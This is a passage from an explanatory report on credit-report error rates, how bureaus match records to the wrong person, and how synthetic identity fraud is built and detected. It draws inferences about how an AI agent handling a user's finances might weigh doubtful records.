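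PERC's participants found possible errors in 19% of reports, but far fewer errors led to a correction. Credit scores rose on 3.1% of reports after disputes, compared with 6.6% in the FTC's study. The FTC says this is likely because people with low scores were under-represented in PERC's sample and participants had to write their own disputes using a guidebook. Only about two-thirds of those who found possible errors confirmed filing a dispute, compared with 91% of disputants in the FTC's study, who received letters ready to sign.

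In a general response to its critics, PERC defended the lack of personal coaching. It argued that coaches might attract people with spare time and put off those who were embarrassed about their debts. It added that some participants might call a true record an error to avoid admitting to it in front of a coach. These are reasonable concerns, but the two studies had almost identical response rates, so coaching does not seem to have put many people off.

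PERC later argued that its results were closer to the FTC's than they looked. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) assumed that people who found an error but didn't dispute it would have succeeded as often as those who disputed one. On that assumption, scores would have risen on 6.4% of PERC's reports, almost the same as the FTC's 6.6%. The share moving to a better risk tier would still have been only 1.2%, compared with the FTC's 2.2%.

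The FTC had already questioned this assumption. When PERC's participants explained why they didn't plan to dispute an error, 61% said it was too minor or they weren't sure it was an error, so their disputes might well have failed more often. The FTC's result is the better guide to the whole population because its participants had a typical range of credit scores and most of them disputed what they found.

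### From people to single records

An agent usually has to judge a single record, and none of the figures above gives the chance that a single record is false. Suppose 100 people each have three credit reports with 20 accounts in each, for a total of 6,000 account records. If 21 of these people each have one false record, then:

- 21 of 100 people have an error, or 21%
- 21 of 300 reports contain an error, or 7%
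- 21 of 6,000 records are false, or 0.35%

All three rates describe the same errors. If Ana's agent took the 21% as the chance that each of her 60 records was false, it would expect about 13 false records, even though 79 of the 100 people in the example have none.

People often confuse the share of consumers with the share of credit reports. Turner and colleagues complain about a news headline that gave the FTC's 5% of consumers as 5% of reports. Their abstract, however, gives the FTC's 2.2% of reports as a share of participants, for whom the correct figure is 5.2%. American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says* gives 0.93% as the share of PERC's consumers whose scores rose by at least 25 points, but the FTC lists it as a share of reports. An agent that looked up error rates online could easily pick up the wrong one.

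The share of people with at least one error also rises as files grow, even if the individual records are no less reliable. Turner and colleagues give the example of a bureau that collects data from ten sources, each of which has an error for 1% of people. If the errors are independent, nearly 10% of people will have at least one error in the combined file. Similarly, when an agent links Ana's bank accounts, cards, loans and credit reports, each new source makes it more likely that at least one of her records is false, but it doesn't make her existing records less trustworthy.

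The FTC did not calculate an error rate per record, because it had no count of all the entries in the reports, but its averages allow a rough estimate. The averages for each group of participants, weighted by group size, come to about 19.6 accounts per report, or 58,000 in total. The bureaus changed 395 disputed entries about ordinary accounts such as loans and credit cards, which is about 0.7% of the accounts.

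Records of debts in collection were much less reliable. The reports listed about 1.1 of these debts on average, or roughly 3,300 in total. Participants disputed 502 entries about them, and the bureaus changed 267, or about 8% of all the debts in collection. By this estimate, a debt like Ana's was more than ten times as likely to need a correction as an ordinary account.

These estimates are approximate because a participant could dispute more than one detail of the same account, and a debt that appears in three reports counts three times. In PERC's study, participants disputed 0.54% of 82,238 accounts, compared with about 1.2% of ordinary accounts in the FTC's study. Both results suggest that around 1% or less of ordinary accounts have a noticeable error.

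Errors also cluster. The 572 disputed reports averaged nearly three disputed entries each, while most reports had none. If Ana's agent confirms one error in her file, it has some reason to check the other entries more closely, especially any that could be wrong for the same reason.

### Errors that the studies miss

People rarely complain about mistakes that help them. If a card company forgot to report a payment that Ana missed, her credit score would be too high, and she would have little reason to point this out. The FTC's associates warned participants that a dispute could also lower their score, and scores fell on only 16 reports, or 3% of those disputed. The FTC considers its figure a minimum. In PERC's study, which had no associates, scores fell on 17% of the disputed reports. An agent that looks only for suspicious debts would also miss errors that help Ana, and it might tell her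 that she can afford a larger mortgage than she can.

Missing records are also hard to count. The FTC's associates learned about a missing account only if the participant noticed and mentioned it. Earlier, Federal Reserve researchers had found gaps by looking at the bureau data directly. In a 1999 sample, about 8% of accounts had a positive balance when the furnisher last reported them but had received no recent update. About a third of open revolving accounts, such as credit cards, had no credit limit listed. By 2003, that share had fallen to 14%.

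A person's whole credit history can also be missing. Which? describes a man whose credit card application failed because the bureau appeared to have no credit history for him. He had included his village in one version of his address but not in another. Every record about him may have been accurate, but an agent reading the empty report could have wrongly concluded that he had never borrowed.

About a quarter of the respondents in Consumer Reports' 2024 survey said they could not access their credit reports, and the error rates exclude them. One failed Experian's identity check because the questions were about an ex-husband and his new wife. People whose files contain somebody else's details may therefore be less likely to appear in the results, which would make mixed files look rarer than they are.

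People can overlook errors even when they read their credit reports. Turner and colleagues suggest adding false entries to reports and counting how many of them people notice. Without such a test, nobody knows how many false entries the FTC's participants missed, even though they had trained help. ToxicBench tests agents in a similar way by altering the output of their tools.

Finally, a bureau may reject a valid dispute. In the FTC's study, 56 people disputed entries without getting any change, and another 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. The FTC calculated that if all the participants' claims had been correct, scores would have risen on 11.6% of reports instead of 6.6%. Even the higher figure could be too low, because it leaves out any errors the participants missed.

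### What an agent can infer from these rates

Neither the FTC nor the other researchers tested agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Still, an agent could reasonably assume at first that an ordinary account in a US credit report is correct, and look more closely at debts in collection.

Asking Ana about the debt is likely to be more informative than any general error rate. Participants in the FTC's study formally disputed 413 collection entries as not belonging to them, and the bureaus changed 209 of those, or 51%. By comparison, about 8% of all debts in collection needed a change.

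Her answer would still not settle the matter. Her debt is probably more likely to be real than the ones the FTC's participants disputed, because she merely doesn't recognise it, whereas they had discussed theirs with a trained associate and then signed a letter denying them. The 51% also measures how often a bureau made a change, not quite how often the participant was right.

When fewer records are false, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. The earlier example with Kraishan's detection rates assumed that 50 of 1,000 records were false, and about one in ten warnings was correct. If only ten were false, which is closer to the rate for ordinary accounts, the agent would flag about six false records and 265 genuine ones, so about one warning in 45 would be correct. For 1,000 debts in collection, 80 of them false, about one warning in six would be correct. An agent could give fewer pointless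 warnings by concentrating on collection entries and on debts that the user denies.

An agent should not base its suspicion of a record on who the user is. White participants in the FTC's study were less likely to have a confirmed error that affected their score, but they also had fewer debts in collection, with an average of 0.7 per report compared with 2.6 for other participants. The FTC thinks this difference may explain the gap in errors. An agent can see whether a record is a debt in collection, so it doesn't need to guess from the user's race or age.

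Doubtful records often appear in more than one report, so finding the $1,840 debt in all three of Ana's reports would do little to confirm it. Participants in the FTC study disputed 934 separate items with known outcomes, 376 of them at two or three bureaus.

The FTC's data are at least 14 years old, and credit reports have changed since then. According to Consumer Reports, the three US bureaus no longer list medical debts in collection that are paid, less than a year old or under $500. The debts still listed may therefore have a different error rate. The 2024 surveys are more recent, but they didn't confirm the errors, so they can't provide a new error rate. None of these studies measured errors in bank transactions, tool outputs or an agent's memory.

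The rates are least useful for estimating how common planted records are. The FTC's figures combine clerical errors with accounts that thieves opened, and they cover errors that had accumulated in ordinary people's files before agents could pay bills. A fraudster can send a fake debt to Ana's agent without getting it into a credit report. If such attacks work, they could become common quickly while the error rate in credit reports stays the same.

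## How does one person's record end up in another person's file?

US credit bureaus have no fully reliable number for each person, so they match records to files by comparing several identifying details. If two people have similar details, one person's debt can end up in the other's file. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Sections 318 and 319* (2004) describes how the three large bureaus matched records, drawing partly on confidential talks with them. Their exact rules were secret then and have probably changed since, but the underlying problem remains.

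### How a bureau chooses a file

A bureau first puts the record's addresses into a standard format, corrects obvious misspellings such as "Smkth" and checks the Social Security number against lists of invalid numbers and of people who have died. Then it looks for a matching file. This is easy if the record updates an account the bureau already has on file, because the account number identifies it, but harder if the account is new.

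The Social Security number should identify the right person in most cases, but more than 10% of the records that furnishers sent had none, and others had the wrong one. Studies of unemployment insurance records suggest that people enter between 0.5% and 4% of these numbers incorrectly. Unlike a credit card number, a Social Security number has no check digit, which is calculated from the other digits so that a small typing error almost always produces an invalid number. A mistyped Social Security number can therefore easily be a valid one that belongs to somebody else. Some siblings also have numbers that differ by only one digit, because their parents applied for both at the same time.

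The bureaus therefore accept a number with one or two wrong digits if the other details fit well, and reject an exact match if nothing else fits. But the other details are unreliable too. About 14% of Americans moved each year when the FTC wrote its report, and people also change their names, use nicknames and leave out apartment numbers. For debts in collection, the identifying details often don't come directly from the person, who then has no chance to correct them. This may be one reason these debts needed many more corrections than ordinary accounts in the FTC's later study.

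When a record closely but imperfectly matches a file, a bureau can make a mistake either by adding the record to that file or by opening a new one. In one of the FTC's examples, a lender reports a new account for K. Smith, aged 26, and the bureau has a file for Kevin Adam Smith, also 26, at the same address. The account is probably Kevin's, but it could belong to Kendra, who has just married him, moved in and taken his surname. If the bureau adds Kendra's account to Kevin's file, it creates a mixed file. If the account is Kevin's and the bureau opens a new file for it, it splits his history between two fragmented files, and a lender who sees only one of them may miss years of on-time payments.

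Loosening the matching rules produces fewer fragmented files but more mixed ones. The bureaus told the FTC that they tolerated fragmented files more readily than mixed ones, because software can merge fragments when better information arrives. For example, if John Doe moves from New York to St Louis and applies for a loan without giving his Social Security number, the bureau opens a new file. When his credit card company later reports his new address with his Social Security number and account number, the bureau can join the two files. One bureau typically had more than 1.5 times as many files as there were people.

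Mixed files are harder to undo, and they tend to grow. Once a bureau puts John B. Smith's account in John A. Smith's file, John B.'s address goes in with it, so his next record matches that file better than the first one did. Lenders may still prefer a bureau that risks mixing files. A default usually costs them more than a repaid loan earns, so they want to see every debt that might be the applicant's.

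A bureau can also pick the wrong file when a lender asks for a report. The FTC cites the case of Jason Turner, who applied for his first credit card and apparently had no file at Equifax. Equifax sent the lender the report of another man with the same name and a similar Social Security number. Turner couldn't fix this through a dispute, because he had no file of his own to correct.

### Scoring a match

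*Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by the Canadian government statisticians Fellegi and Sunter, sets out a standard way to handle such uncertainty. It isn't public whether the credit bureaus use this method, but it shows how a reasonable rule can produce a mixed file. Britain's justice system uses the method to link prison, probation and court records. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, the software treats any two records as belonging to the same person if their match probability is above a set threshold.

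The method needs two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the Splink software, explains m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A missing field adds nothing. Each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

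Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Pairs of records that score above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person examines the "possible links" in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this rule leaves as few pairs undecided as possible.

Two people whom the FTC invented make a good test. Eli C. Whitney was born in 1955, and Eli W. Whitney, probably his son, was born in 1982 and lives at the same address. Suppose the son stops paying his first credit card, and a collector reports the debt without his middle initial or Social Security number. The bureau has no file for the son, so it compares the debt with his father's file. The values of m and u here are assumptions:

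| Field | m | u | Result | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 0.001 | Agrees | log₂(0.95/0.001) | 9.9 |
| Address | 0.8 | 0.0001 | Agrees | log₂(0.8/0.0001) | 13.0 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.0001 | Differs | log₂(0.02/0.9999) | −5.6 |

The total is 17.2 before rounding. If the upper threshold is 15, the son's debt goes into his father's file, even though their birth dates are 27 years apart. If the son had already had a file, the matching birth date would have given that file a score of 36.1, and the bureau would have chosen it instead.

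### Why relatives break the calculation

Adding the weights for name and address means assuming that, when two records belong to different people, a match on name doesn't change the chance of a match on address. Fellegi and Sunter state this assumption explicitly. With the values above, it implies that only one in 10 million pairs of different people shares both a name and an address (0.001 × 0.0001). That may be reasonable for strangers, but relatives often live together, and some sons have their father's name.

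Suppose that among different people at the same address, one pair in 50 shares a name. Once the bureau knows that the addresses agree, the matching name adds log₂(0.95/0.02), or 5.6 points, instead of 9.9. The total falls to 12.9, below the threshold of 15, so the bureau no longer links the debt to the father automatically. The figure of one in 50 is also an assumption, but any rate above about one in 215 would bring the total below the threshold.

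An unusual name makes the error worse. Fellegi and Sunter give rare names more weight, which makes sense for unrelated people, who are unlikely to share one. But a son can inherit a rare name as easily as a common one. If u for the name were 0.00001, the father's file would score 23.9.

The difference in birth dates could also have counted more heavily against a match. The calculation gives a 27-year gap the same weight as a single mistyped digit, although two records of the same person are much less likely to differ by 27 years than by one typo. Fellegi and Sunter allow a field to have several levels of agreement, so a bureau could give large gaps a stronger negative weight.

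Statisticians have known about the independence problem for decades. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of the field, describes models that allow for fields that tend to agree together, and reports that these models performed better. Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, give a procedure for finding such fields and apply it to a county health department's patient registry. Their model fit the data better overall, but a better fit doesn't guarantee fewer wrong links.

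Even with a correct score, the probability of a match also depends on how likely a match was before anyone compared the fields. A score of 17.2 multiplies the odds by about 152,000. If one in 1,000 compared pairs is a true match, a pair with this score has a 99% chance of being one. If only one in a million is, the chance is about 13%. Splink includes these starting odds as a separate weight.

### Would stricter rules help?

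Congress had asked the FTC to examine the simple remedy of requiring more identifying details to match. One version called for an exact match on first name, last name, Social Security number, address and ZIP code.

The FTC expected this rule to prevent almost all new mixed files, but a record without a Social Security number could never be added to an existing file, and people who moved or changed their name could lose the link to their earlier history. The bureaus estimated that applying the rule to lenders' requests would block at least half of the reports the bureaus were supplying. Since 1997, California had applied a milder rule that let a bureau give a retailer a report only if at least three details matched. The bureaus estimated that this blocked more than 10% of reports to retailers there.

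Counting matching details is also a poor way to tell people apart. The two Whitneys share a first name, last name, address, ZIP code and phone number, but are probably different people. The FTC contrasts them with "Thomas Edison" and "Edison Thomas", whose records match exactly on little more than the address. Those two records probably belong to one man, because someone could easily have swapped his first and last names, and the recorded birth dates are less than a year apart.

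The FTC was concerned that stricter matching could do more harm than good, but it couldn't measure the harm or the benefit well. The estimates of lost reports came from the bureaus, which would have had to follow the rule. Nobody had a reliable count of mixed files. The bureaus' estimates of the share of disputes that uncovered one ranged from less than 0.2% to almost 5%, perhaps because they classified disputes differently. The FTC also relied on the dispute system to limit the harm from mixed files, although it acknowledged that some people had great difficulty removing another person's accounts from their file and keeping them out.

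The FTC expected strict matching rules to do the most harm to people who move often, change their names or have names that others tend to misspell. Research on health records suggests a similar pattern. *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* notes that exact matching misses many true links and that earlier studies found linkage errors to be most common among the most vulnerable groups. In its simulations, weights that accounted for differences between people reduced the resulting bias.

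### Matching by name alone

The loosest matching compares only names. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a US Nissan dealership. The salesman refused because Ramirez's TransUnion credit report had an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of people with whom Americans may not do business. The list includes terrorists and drug traffickers.

According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (9th Cir. 2020), this happened because TransUnion's supplier compared only first and last names. The report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 but listed one supposed match as born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, so it already contained evidence against both. With the assumed values from the Whitney example, a matching name and a different birth date score 4.2, far below 15.

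TransUnion already matched tax liens and bankruptcies more carefully, requiring at least one more matching detail, such as an address or birth date. In 2010, another appeals court upheld a verdict against it over a similar alert and suggested checking birth dates. TransUnion responded by requiring names to match exactly, which cut its false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. But hardly any ordinary car buyers are on the list, so nearly all the remaining alerts could still be wrong, and TransUnion couldn't confirm that any of its alerts were correct.

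Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody had shown that the alerts in their files had harmed them. The decision was about who may seek damages in federal court and did not make name-only matching acceptable.

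Later that year, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, concluded in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) that matching by name alone violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The CFPB withdrew this opinion on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons, such as lowering the burden on companies and reducing its own enforcement work, but did not argue that name-only matching was accurate. It also said that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

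The withdrawal didn't change the Act or overturn the 2010 ruling. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, argues that lawyers can still use the reasoning in withdrawn guidance, because courts look for the best reading of the law. A bureau that matches by name alone still risks losing in court, but the risk of action by the CFPB is lower.

### How an agent could link a record to the right person

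None of this research tested AI agents, so what follows is inference. An agent faces a similar problem whenever it decides whether a debt, an invoice or a payee's account belongs to the right person.

Checking whether the values are plausible won't solve it. If the $1,840 debt belongs to another woman, its amount, date and creditor will all look right, just as the revenue did in ToxicBench when the proxy swapped the store names. The agent needs to compare the details that identify the debtor:

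| Field | What it can tell apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original account number | Accounts within one household | The agent may see only part of it |
| Birth date | Parents and children | Invoices rarely include it, and twins share it |
| Social Security number | Most people, including relatives | It is often missing or partly hidden, and it has no check digit |
| Full name, including any "Jr." | Most strangers and some relatives | People use initials and nicknames and change their names |
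| Current and past addresses | Most strangers | Relatives share them, and neighbours do if the apartment number is missing |
| Phone number | Little that the address doesn't | Relatives may share it, and it may change when they move |

An agent should treat a matching name, address and phone number as overlapping evidence, because relatives can share all three. To tell members of a household apart, it needs a birth date, a Social Security number or an account number that it can trace to one of them.

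An agent should also notice which fields are missing. Suppose another woman with Ana's name lives in her building, and the collector's record leaves out the apartment number, birth date and Social Security number. The name and address alone score 22.9, which is more than the Whitneys' 17.2, even though the record contains less information. The Whitneys scored lower only because their records included birth dates that didn't match. Reporting "no conflicts found" could give Ana false confidence, so the agent would do better to tell her that it couldn't distinguish her from her neighbour using this record.

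For an invoice, the agent could compare the customer number, service address and dates with earlier invoices from the same company. For a payee, it could compare the account number with the one Ana used last time. A check digit helps only with typing errors, so the wrong payee's number will pass if Ana's agent copies it correctly.

Unlike a bureau, Ana's agent can ask her where she used to live, whether she has changed her name and whether a relative shares it. But the agent should save only what she confirms. If it wrongly stores her neighbour's old address as one of Ana's, the neighbour's other debts will start to match too, just as John B. Smith's records did.

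These weights are valid only if any agreement between different people's details is accidental. A fraudster who knows Ana's name, address and birth date can copy them onto an invented debt, which would then score 36.1. A high score therefore shows that a record describes Ana, but not that she owes the money. A fraudster can also exploit the matching rules by borrowing under an invented name with Ana's Social Security number, which may create a separate file that she never sees.

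## How are fabricated identities built, and how often are they caught?

When someone borrows under an invented name, the credit file can accurately record real loans, payments and balances, yet describe a person who doesn't exist. An agent that checks such a file one record at a time may find nothing wrong. US lenders, and the companies that sell them fraud detection, have tried for years to catch these synthetic identities. Their results don't involve AI agents, but they show how hard it is to detect planted records designed to look ordinary.

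### From a refused application to a disappearance

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes three ways to make a synthetic identity. A fraudster can invent every detail, slightly alter a real person's details, or combine real details with invented ones. In the paper's example, 30-year-old "Sam" has a fictitious name and birth date, but his Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old. Fraudsters often use the numbers of children, elderly people and homeless people, who are less likely to check their credit reports.

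Sam's life as a borrower has five stages:

1. The fraudster puts together Sam's details.
2. Sam applies for credit. The lender asks a credit bureau for his report, learns that he has no history and usually refuses him. However, the lender's request causes the bureau to open a file on him.
3. Sam keeps applying until a lender accepts him.
4. For months or years, he borrows modestly and repays on time, so his credit score and his limits rise. He may also gain a history by becoming an authorised user, someone whom a cardholder allows to use their account.
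5. He borrows up to his limits and disappears. Lenders call this a bust-out.

A fraudster who invents a person can take more time than one who impersonates a real person, because there is no impersonated victim who will eventually notice. In 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people over a scheme that had run for roughly ten years. The group created more than 7,000 synthetic identities, obtained more than 25,000 credit cards and stole more than $200 million.

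Suppose Sam's file lists a card with a $500 limit, 18 on-time payments and a balance of $40. The card company would truthfully confirm every record even though the identity that connects them is false, because the card exists, someone made all 18 payments, and the balance is right.

The file can't confirm that identity either, because the bureau created the file from the details on Sam's application. Checking his next application against it only compares the fraudster's information with itself. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) cautions that a credit file can look like "proof of life" without proving that the person exists.

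Some synthetic identities have false records in their credit files. The group in the 2013 case set up sham companies that reported backdated account openings and false debt repayments to the bureaus. Checking individual records could have exposed those, but it wouldn't expose a fraudster who really makes the payments.

The person whose number Sam uses may not find out for years. According to the Federal Reserve, bureaus and lenders generally presume that the first person to establish credit under a number is its rightful holder. The child could therefore have to prove who she is when she applies for a student loan at 18. A congressional report quoted by US senators Scott and Crapo (2022) also describes people with little credit history as vulnerable. Ana's long credit history probably protects her from losing this presumption, but not from a mixed file.

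### Where the 85 to 95 percent figure comes from

Articles often repeat that fraud detection misses 85% to 95% of synthetic identities. The figure comes from *Slipping through the cracks*, a report by ID Analytics, a US company that sold identity checks to lenders. The Federal Reserve dates the report to 2019.

ID Analytics estimated that traditional fraud models, such as those for catching identity theft, failed to flag as high-risk 85% to 95% of the applicants it had identified as synthetic.

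The figure's meaning broadened as others repeated it. PYMNTS's *The Fraud That 85 Percent Of Fraud Detection Systems Miss* applies it to "risk detection systems" in general, and its headline turns the share of identities missed into a share of systems that miss them. Equifax cites an unnamed source for a similar claim, that 95% of synthetic identities pass onboarding, the checks made on a new customer. The two figures measure different things, because a lender whose fraud model fails to flag Sam can still turn him away for having no credit history, which is what usually happens the first time he applies.

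The Federal Reserve doesn't explain how ID Analytics decided afterwards which applicants were synthetic, or what score counted as high-risk. Its papers variously call these applicants "identified", "potential" and "likely" synthetics. If some were real people, the traditional models were right not to flag them, and the true miss rate was lower. It was probably higher if ID Analytics overlooked the most convincing identities.

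In an earlier study, *Synthetic Identity Fraud Rate Increases More Than 100 Percent Over Three Years*, ID Analytics reported that the number of synthetic identities was falling, but the fraud rate among them rose by 125.9% between 2010 and 2013. The company could calculate that rate only if it also counted synthetic identities with no detected fraud. If the later report defined synthetic identities similarly, some of the applicants that traditional models missed may have caused no loss. ID Analytics also had a commercial reason to publicise the weaknesses of other models, since it sold an alternative.

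The figure is best read as a historical estimate for models that companies had built to catch identity theft, a different crime. Those models detect signs that someone is misusing a real person's details, often in a hurry, while Sam behaves like a patient new customer. Models built for synthetic identities can do much better. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its machine learning tool had flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests, but the Federal Reserve doesn't give the share of genuine applicants the tool also flagged.

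### How many applicants are synthetic?

Most estimates come from companies that sell fraud detection and benefit when lenders worry about fraud. Their figures need careful reading but are still useful, because these companies have data that few outsiders can see.

SentiLink, one of these companies, told the Federal Reserve in 2020 that it found synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts. It estimated that the rate could reach 2.7% at some institutions. The data came from smaller institutions and may not represent the whole industry.

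SentiLink now publishes an identity fraud rate for applications every six months. SentiLink (2025) reported that the rate fell during the second half of 2024. *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 1H 2025?* (Custer, 2025) and *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* (Custer, 2026) give the company's averages for the next two half-years, each based on more than 236 million applications. *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (SentiLink, 2026) gives the latest figures.

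| Period | Synthetic identities | Identity theft |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | Fell from 1% to 0.75% | Rose sharply |
| First half of 2025 | 0.87% | 4.81% |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.58% | 5.61% |
| First half of 2026 | Lower than a year earlier, within a range of 0.5% to 0.9% | Higher than in any earlier report |

These rates cover applications, including ones that lenders refused, so they aren't comparable with the 2020 figures for new accounts. SentiLink calculates the rates from the probability of fraud it assigns to each application, without waiting for fraud to be confirmed. One invented person can apply many times, so synthetic identities may make up a smaller share of applicants than of applications.

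In the second half of 2025, suspected identity theft was almost ten times as common as suspected synthetic fraud. So if Ana finds an account she never opened, it's more likely that somebody impersonated her than that an invented person used her number. This is an inference from application rates, because SentiLink doesn't measure what ends up in people's credit files.

Estimators also disagree about whom to count. SentiLink includes real people who use their own name and birth date with somebody else's Social Security number, for example to hide unpaid debts. It excludes typing errors and people who use another number because they have none of their own. A broad definition could more than triple the apparent size of the problem. In a loan portfolio that Security Magazine describes, 21.3% of the people who defaulted had manipulated their identity in some way, but only 6.1% of the written-off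 debts belonged to truly fabricated identities.

### How much do they cost?

The most quoted loss estimate, from the consultancy Auriemma Group, is $6 billion for US lenders in 2016. *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also mentions an estimate of $20 billion for 2020, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston took from another study. Research by the firm Datos puts the 2020 figure at only $1.8 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. TransUnion estimates how much lenders could still lose.

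| Estimator | Amount | What it covers | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auriemma | $6 billion in 2016 | Losses of US lenders | Sells advice to lenders |
| Datos | $1.8 billion in 2020 and $2.94 billion in 2025 | US losses on unsecured credit | Mitek, a seller of identity checks, distributes the report |
| TransUnion | $3.3 billion at the end of 2024 | Possible losses on open US cards, car loans and personal loans | Sells fraud detection |
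| US Treasury's financial crimes unit | $182 million in 2021 | Suspicious activity that financial institutions reported | No product to sell |

The Treasury figure comes from about 3,000 reports and is probably far too low, because lenders often don't recognise this kind of fraud. The other figures cover different types of credit and mix past losses with possible future ones, so comparing them can't establish a trend. Even within the Datos research, the growth rate is uncertain. Biometric Update reports a baseline increase of roughly 16% a year, but a rise from $1.8 billion to $2.94 billion in five years is only about 10% a year.

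Coalesce, a company that sells AI to lenders, told the Federal Reserve that synthetic identities made up less than 1% of loans but slightly more than 20% of losses. Its data also came from smaller institutions. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that they make up 10% to 15% of written-off debts in a typical portfolio of unsecured loans. Both estimates fit Sam's behaviour, since he borrows as much as he can before he stops paying.

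### Has generative AI made the problem worse?

According to Datos' *The Synthetic Identity Crisis*, generative AI helps fraudsters create identities quickly, forge realistic documents and automate the months of good behaviour. About 40% of the financial institutions in the research said they were already seeing more attacks linked to AI. This figure reflects what fraud managers believe, and they may not be able to tell how a fraudster made a document.

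LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identity Fraud Risk* reports that synthetic identities rose from 1.4% to 11% of all reported fraud worldwide in 2025, while SentiLink's rate for US applications fell. These findings can both be correct because LexisNexis measures a share of reported fraud and SentiLink measures a share of applications. Biometric Update also links the LexisNexis increase to Latin America, where regulated gambling has grown.

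SentiLink's falling rate could mean that fraudsters are trying less often, or that better fakes are getting past its models. Neither company isolates the effect of AI. Still, convincing documents have become cheap to produce, so an agent should treat a realistic payslip or identity card as weak evidence that the person named on it exists.

### Signals that give an invented person away

The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) recommends looking beyond the details on an application to how they fit together and whether other applicants share them. Each signal also has innocent explanations:

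| Signal | Genuine people who may show it |
|---|---|
| Several names with one Social Security number | People who mistyped a number or changed their name |
| Many applicants with the same address or phone | Relatives and flatmates |
| Many applications from one device or internet connection | Members of a household who share a computer |
| Many authorised users on one account | Large families |
| A credit history that is too short for the stated age | Immigrants and people who have only recently gained access to credit |
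| A Social Security number issued after 2011 | Immigrants and children |

The Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random in June 2011. Before then, the first three digits indicated a region and the other digits followed a predictable order, so a lender could check whether a number matched the applicant's history. A 40-year-old with a randomly assigned number may deserve a closer look. But the first people born after the change will turn 18 in 2029, and from then on a random number won't help lenders spot fabricated identities among the youngest borrowers.

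A thin history is suspicious mainly when it conflicts with other details. The Federal Reserve's examples of such conflicts include a 40-year-old with a six-month credit file and a 50-year-old whose email address is six months old and who has no active account older than five years. Missing records outside the credit system can also point to a fabricated identity. According to Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data*, TransUnion looks for people who seem to have no family, property or vehicle. Many real people have no car or house, so a lender that relied on this signal alone would mostly penalise the poor.

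Shared details are more useful when a lender combines them through link analysis, which connects applications or accounts that have something in common. Suppose Sam and Lee give the same phone number, Lee and Kim give the same address, and Kim and Joe apply from the same device. The links put all four in one group, even though Sam and Joe share no details. If Sam then busts out and the lender records the loss as fraud, it can examine the other three before they do the same.

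The same links could connect four students who share a flat, so link analysis depends on details that make an innocent explanation unlikely, such as dozens of people with different surnames and home cities who are all authorised users on the same accounts. It is used to find supposedly different people who have too much in common, whereas bureaus use matching to decide whether two records belong to one person.

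More data makes these patterns easier to find. A bank that receives one application from Sam sees no group, while a company that serves hundreds of lenders may see that he has applied elsewhere with a different Social Security number. SentiLink combines such links with the applicant's details, contact information and length of history into a score from 0 to 1,000. The Federal Reserve's *Next-Level Detection Through Machine Learning* favours such models over fixed rules alone, because people have to keep updating the rules as fraudsters change their methods.

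### Asking the Social Security Administration

A lender can also check an applicant's details with the Social Security Administration, which issues Social Security numbers. Since June 2020, the agency has run an electronic service that compares a name, birth date and Social Security number with its records. If Sam's number belongs to a five-year-old with another name, the service should report that the details don't match.

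But a "no" is often wrong because of the same typing errors, nicknames and name changes that hamper credit bureaus. In early 2021, SentiLink, which sells access to the service, found that about 5% of checks failed and that 75% of those failures were not malicious. In a later SentiLink analysis of more than 30 million checks, that share was 69%, according to the blog Frank on Fraud. SentiLink has also estimated that 46% of failures involve details that closely match the agency's record and are probably not fraudulent.

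For years, the service didn't reveal which detail had failed to match. Ten of the 16 industry participants that the GAO interviewed said this made the results less useful. The Social Security Administration objected that more detail could help fraudsters learn how its matching worked, but later announced that it would provide more (Social Security Administration, 2025). The response now identifies the detail that doesn't match, according to the agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* page. A lender can therefore tell a wrong surname from a wrong birth date, but still has to work out why the detail is wrong.

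Some failures may come from the Social Security Administration's (SSA) own software. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) describes an audit of systems that match data from prisons, employers and state authorities. Auditors picked 30 rejected reports and found that the systems could have accepted all 30 with better matching rules. One system had a defect that stopped it from matching surnames with exactly seven letters. Staff had known about the defect since at least July 2015 and had not fixed it by August 2025.

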